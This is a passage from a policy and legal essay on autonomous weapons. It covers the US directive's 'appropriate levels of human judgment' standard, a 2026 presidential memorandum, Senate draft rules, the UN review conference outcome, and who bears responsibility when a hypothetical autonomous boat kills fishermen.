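The directive's flexible standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" applies to a weapon's design. Miller reports that American diplomats prefer to ask whether machines help carry out what commanders and operators intend. They object to the phrase "meaningful human control" as ambiguous. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" is hardly more precise, but it allows for a judgment that a commander makes before activation.

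Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. The directive exempts:

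- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, if they target only equipment such as missiles
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels on operations, again only against equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as jamming

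None of these covers the strait boat, which works without supervision and uses lethal force, so it would need both approvals. The officials would be approving the boat, not the order it carries through the strait. The commander and staff decide whether that order reflects enough human judgement.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review but not the legal one. Under a law Congress has since enacted, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any waiver and give its rationale, the weapon concerned and the expected duration. The duty also covers waivers under any later directive that replaces this one, but if a new directive dropped the senior review, there would be no waivers to report.

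### The overdue revision

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 of 5 June 2026 required a new directive by 3 September, but no text appears to be public yet. On 23 September, Wood and Hamilton still described the existing review as the one in force. The department may have finished a version without publishing it.

The memorandum partly indicates what a new version should contain. The White House wants AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", and has ordered the military to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. It also wants rigorous testing, and has given officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard testing methods for review. The memorandum does not mention "human judgment", so it neither protects nor abolishes the current standard.

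Its definition of a controllable system as one that people can monitor and correct "as needed" could cause problems for weapons without a communications link. Read strictly, the definition excludes the strait boat, because a gun lock that acts at noon regardless of what has happened does not correct anything the boat has done.

In its letter, Senator Gallego's office questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse the risks of a change. It also asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire, and whether the Pentagon had briefed allies about autonomous weapons in or crossing their territory. A late directive might mean that officials are taking such questions seriously, or that they disagree.

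The memorandum also requires the government to ensure that no vendor can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system the military depends on without federal knowledge and approval. This followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which refused to drop its safeguards against domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then blacklisted the company as a supply chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. The rule would prevent a supplier from switching off the strait boat's software mid-mission. It would also prevent the supplier from fixing a dangerous fault without the government's approval.

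The Pentagon is reorganising how it buys and uses these weapons. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, which is meant to combine procurement with operations so that users and engineers can adapt quickly (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The target date for its first operational capability is 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Faster feedback from users could improve the weapons, but a command under pressure to field them should not be the only body that tests them.

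### The Senate's draft rules

The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to specify more fully what "appropriate" judgement requires. Its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027, finished on 10 June, would require weapons to let operators supervise them and to include ways to intervene or end an attack. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) lists further requirements, including fail-safes that allow manual control, monitoring data for the people in charge, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, so the Pentagon could not remove it on its own.

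If every covered weapon had to allow supervision, a boat that worked only without a communications link would not comply. The navy might fit a link and then send the boat where the link does not work, which would satisfy the wording of the rule but not its purpose. The Pentagon would press for a reading in which an automatic cut-off is enough. Congress would do better to state whether the rule requires a working link, an installed link or only an automatic cut-off.

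The record-keeping rule would be useful on either reading. The US military has told Airwars that it cannot say whether particular strikes relied on machine learning, and records of target selection would show whether they did. The draft would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are valuable because they usually outnumber accidents. If the strait boat aims at a fishing boat and doesn't fire only because the gun jams, the log still records the mistake that would have killed the crew.

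Much of the testing would fall to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. According to Liang, the Pentagon's budget request cut that office's funding by two-thirds. A legal duty to test realistically will achieve little if the office has too few people to organise the trials.

The House committee's version, approved on 5 June, is shorter. It would require the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind, but would leave more of the details to the department. Liang called the Senate rules' path to final passage uncertain. As of early December, no final act containing them appears to be public, so they remain proposals. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January, the next Congress will have to start again.

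### The UN talks after the review conference

International rules are further away. The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 states parties, ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

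States disagree mainly over whether existing law is enough. According to JURIST, the United States favoured voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the law of war already covers these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one.

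China took a narrower position in a 2022 working paper, which proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. The characteristics of these weapons include no human intervention at all and no way to end an attack. A ban that required all of those characteristics would probably not cover the strait boat, because the boat locks its gun at noon. A state can support such a ban and still develop most of the weapons that worry other governments.

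Løvold, who supports binding rules, describes the text getting weaker during the last night. At about two in the morning, the draft instrument was still to include "prohibitions and restrictions", but by half past three that phrase had gone too. The convention works by consensus, so Russia or the United States could also block a binding result in 2028.

Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC (2026) said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate for negotiations. The Swiss view is defensible because the group now has a task and a date, but the mandate does not commit any state to accept limits.

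Supporters of a treaty could negotiate outside the convention, without the states that object, as others did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Such a treaty would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined, but it could still affect what their allies buy and which weapons may operate from bases in allied countries.

### Who answers for an unlawful attack

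Suppose that at 09:40 the strait boat fires on a fishing boat and kills its crew of four. The log shows that the software misidentified a winch as a mounted gun and that the crew did not respond to two warnings. Every condition in the order appeared to be met, so the strait boat acted as its order required.

The deaths alone do not make the attack unlawful, because an attacker who takes all feasible precautions can still make an honest mistake. It would be unlawful if, for example, trials had shown that the software mistakes winches for guns and the navy still sent the boat among fishing boats. The boat cannot be punished, but the commander, the people who wrote the order, the developer or the state could be responsible, and more than one may be at fault.

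#### The commander

Miller uses the doctrine of command responsibility as a model for the control that people need over an autonomous weapon. Under that doctrine, commanders are criminally liable for their subordinates' war crimes if they knew or should have known of them and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. On this model, the weapon's design must let commanders understand its abilities and limits and explain these to their forces, restrict at least the time and place in which it operates, and investigate the causes of unexpected actions.

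He gives the example of a hypothetical weapon that hunts tanks and raises slightly more false alarms than a person would. A commander could set up roadblocks and use the weapon only on stretches of road far from towns, at hours with little civilian traffic. She could send her helicopters to the towns, where pilots are better than the weapon at telling fighters from civilians. Closer to a town, she might also need no-fire areas or direct supervision. She has to add more controls when the weapon's test results are weaker.

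In the strait, the commander's liability would depend on what was in the test report and how he or she responded to it. Ignoring a warning about winches would be hard to defend, and so would failing to read the report, because commanders have a duty to seek out reasonably available information. If a superior had wrongly assured the commander that the boat was reliable, Miller expects the superior to be answerable for the poor training, and perhaps the commander too, if he or she should have known better.

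The doctrine of command responsibility covers crimes committed by subordinates, so it does not directly apply to an autonomous boat, which has no intentions and therefore cannot commit a war crime. A court would have to extend the doctrine to weapons or convict the commander for his or her own conduct. Convicting the commander this way requires a guilty state of mind. Judges at the International Criminal Court have generally required near-certainty that the result would follow, whereas the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness in cases of attacks on civilians. A commander who knowingly took a 45% chance of hitting a fishing boat might therefore be guilty under the tribunal's standard but not under the International Criminal Court's.

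#### The drafter and the developer

The people who encoded the order could share the blame. A programmer who deliberately left out the rule protecting fishing boats could be guilty of a crime. One who forgot it would more likely face discipline, since carelessness alone is seldom a war crime. The same would probably apply to a legal adviser who approved the English text but never saw the encoded version. The navy can at least trace such errors if it records who wrote, translated and approved each rule.

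A developer who hid the winch problem would be an obvious target for a lawsuit, but military contractors in the United States have a strong defence. The Supreme Court set out its conditions in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine co-pilot who drowned in a helicopter whose escape hatch opened outwards. A contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that the contractor knew about and the government did not.

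Hiding a known fault would defeat this defence. An unknown fault is harder to judge, because software that learns from examples has no precise specification for what a winch looks like. The government may have approved only a target such as 99% accuracy, and a court would have to decide whether that is precise enough. The court might also dismiss the case on the separate ground that it arose from combat.

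#### The argument that a gap remains

Critics such as the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argue that sometimes nobody is guilty. In reply, Miller considers a case in which the navy tested the boat properly, the commander set sensible limits and the boat still did something nobody could have foreseen. Miller accepts that the commander would not be criminally liable, but denies that this is a loophole. If the guidance system of a satellite-guided bomb fails and the bomb hits a house, the pilot has probably committed no crime either. The commander must then investigate and prevent a repetition, and can be liable for failing to do so. On this view, once an action has happened, it is no longer unforeseeable.

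Miller is right that accidents without a culprit are not unique to autonomous weapons. The claim that such an accident can happen only once is less convincing, because each new kind of mistake can cause another. The boat may mistake a winch for a gun and, a month later, a rolled-up net for a missile. Retraining can also introduce new faults. If the navy sends out ten boats on the same morning, all of them may make the same mistake before anyone can investigate.

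For the bomb, investigators can compare someone's choice of target with what happened. No one decided to attack this fishing boat, so investigators have to assess the broader decision to send the armed boat into a strait full of fishing boats for six hours with a certain expected error rate.

Good testing makes that decision easier to judge. A commander who knows only that the boat passed 300 trials also knows that its failure rate could still be 1%. The commander could not have foreseen which crew would die, but can hardly claim that a wrong attack was unforeseeable. The decision can then be judged by whether it was reasonable to accept that risk, given the value of the convoy and the alternatives. This narrows the responsibility gap, but it also gives a careless navy a reason to test less, so the duty to seek information matters.

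An investigation must also be able to find the cause. Miller considers it essential that people can review an AI's actions, and the directive requires technology that is "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". In the strait, investigators could edit the winch out of the recorded image and run the software again. If the label changed from "attack boat" to "fishing boat", they would have strong evidence that the winch caused the error. Miller thinks that if investigators could not find a cause, commanders would probably have to restrict the weapon severely or stop using it.

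#### Deveraux's four pillars

Deveraux wants to assign many of these duties before a weapon is used. His framework has four pillars:

| Pillar | What he proposes | In the strait |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | Formal training for people who plan or use these weapons, run by one responsible organisation | The commander and planners qualify on the boat before writing its order |
| Authority | A trained staff's normal planning process is enough judgement to launch, without sending every decision to a very senior level | The local commander can send the boat |
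| Restrictions | General limits on targets and situations, plus a checklist for each mission | The area, the six hours and the protected vessels |
| Accountability | Set procedures for reporting and investigating mishaps, and a shared database like the one for aviation safety | Every navy unit with the same boat learns about the winch |

Deveraux complements Miller's model of when a commander is at fault by giving the commander training and a procedure that make fault less likely. A qualified planner would probably have asked how the software performs on fishing boats with deck equipment.

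However, if a proper planning process counts as sufficient judgement under the authority pillar, completing that process may become a defence in itself. Everyone could hold the right certificate and complete every step, and no one would be at fault for the deaths of the four fishermen. Deveraux also wants the organisation that oversees training to be involved in investigations. That organisation would know the weapon well, but it would also have an interest in keeping it in service, so an outside investigator should lead.

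#### The state

Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. Sending the boat is such an act, so the state is responsible even if the drafter, the commander and the developer each made only a small mistake and no individual is found guilty.

Enforcement is much weaker. The fishermen's families usually cannot bring a claim themselves and depend on their government to pursue it, often against a state that does not accept any court's jurisdiction. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in 1996, eight years after the attack. The United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million but did not admit legal liability.

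In *War Torts* (2016), Crootof proposed making states liable for serious violations by their autonomous weapons, whether or not anyone intended them. This would compensate the families of the four people killed and give the state a financial reason to test its weapons well, though it would not punish anyone for the deaths. Governments could agree to it in the instrument that the UN expert group is due to draft. A single navy could act sooner by promising, before the boat sails, to compensate any civilians the boat harms and to give its logs to an outside investigator.
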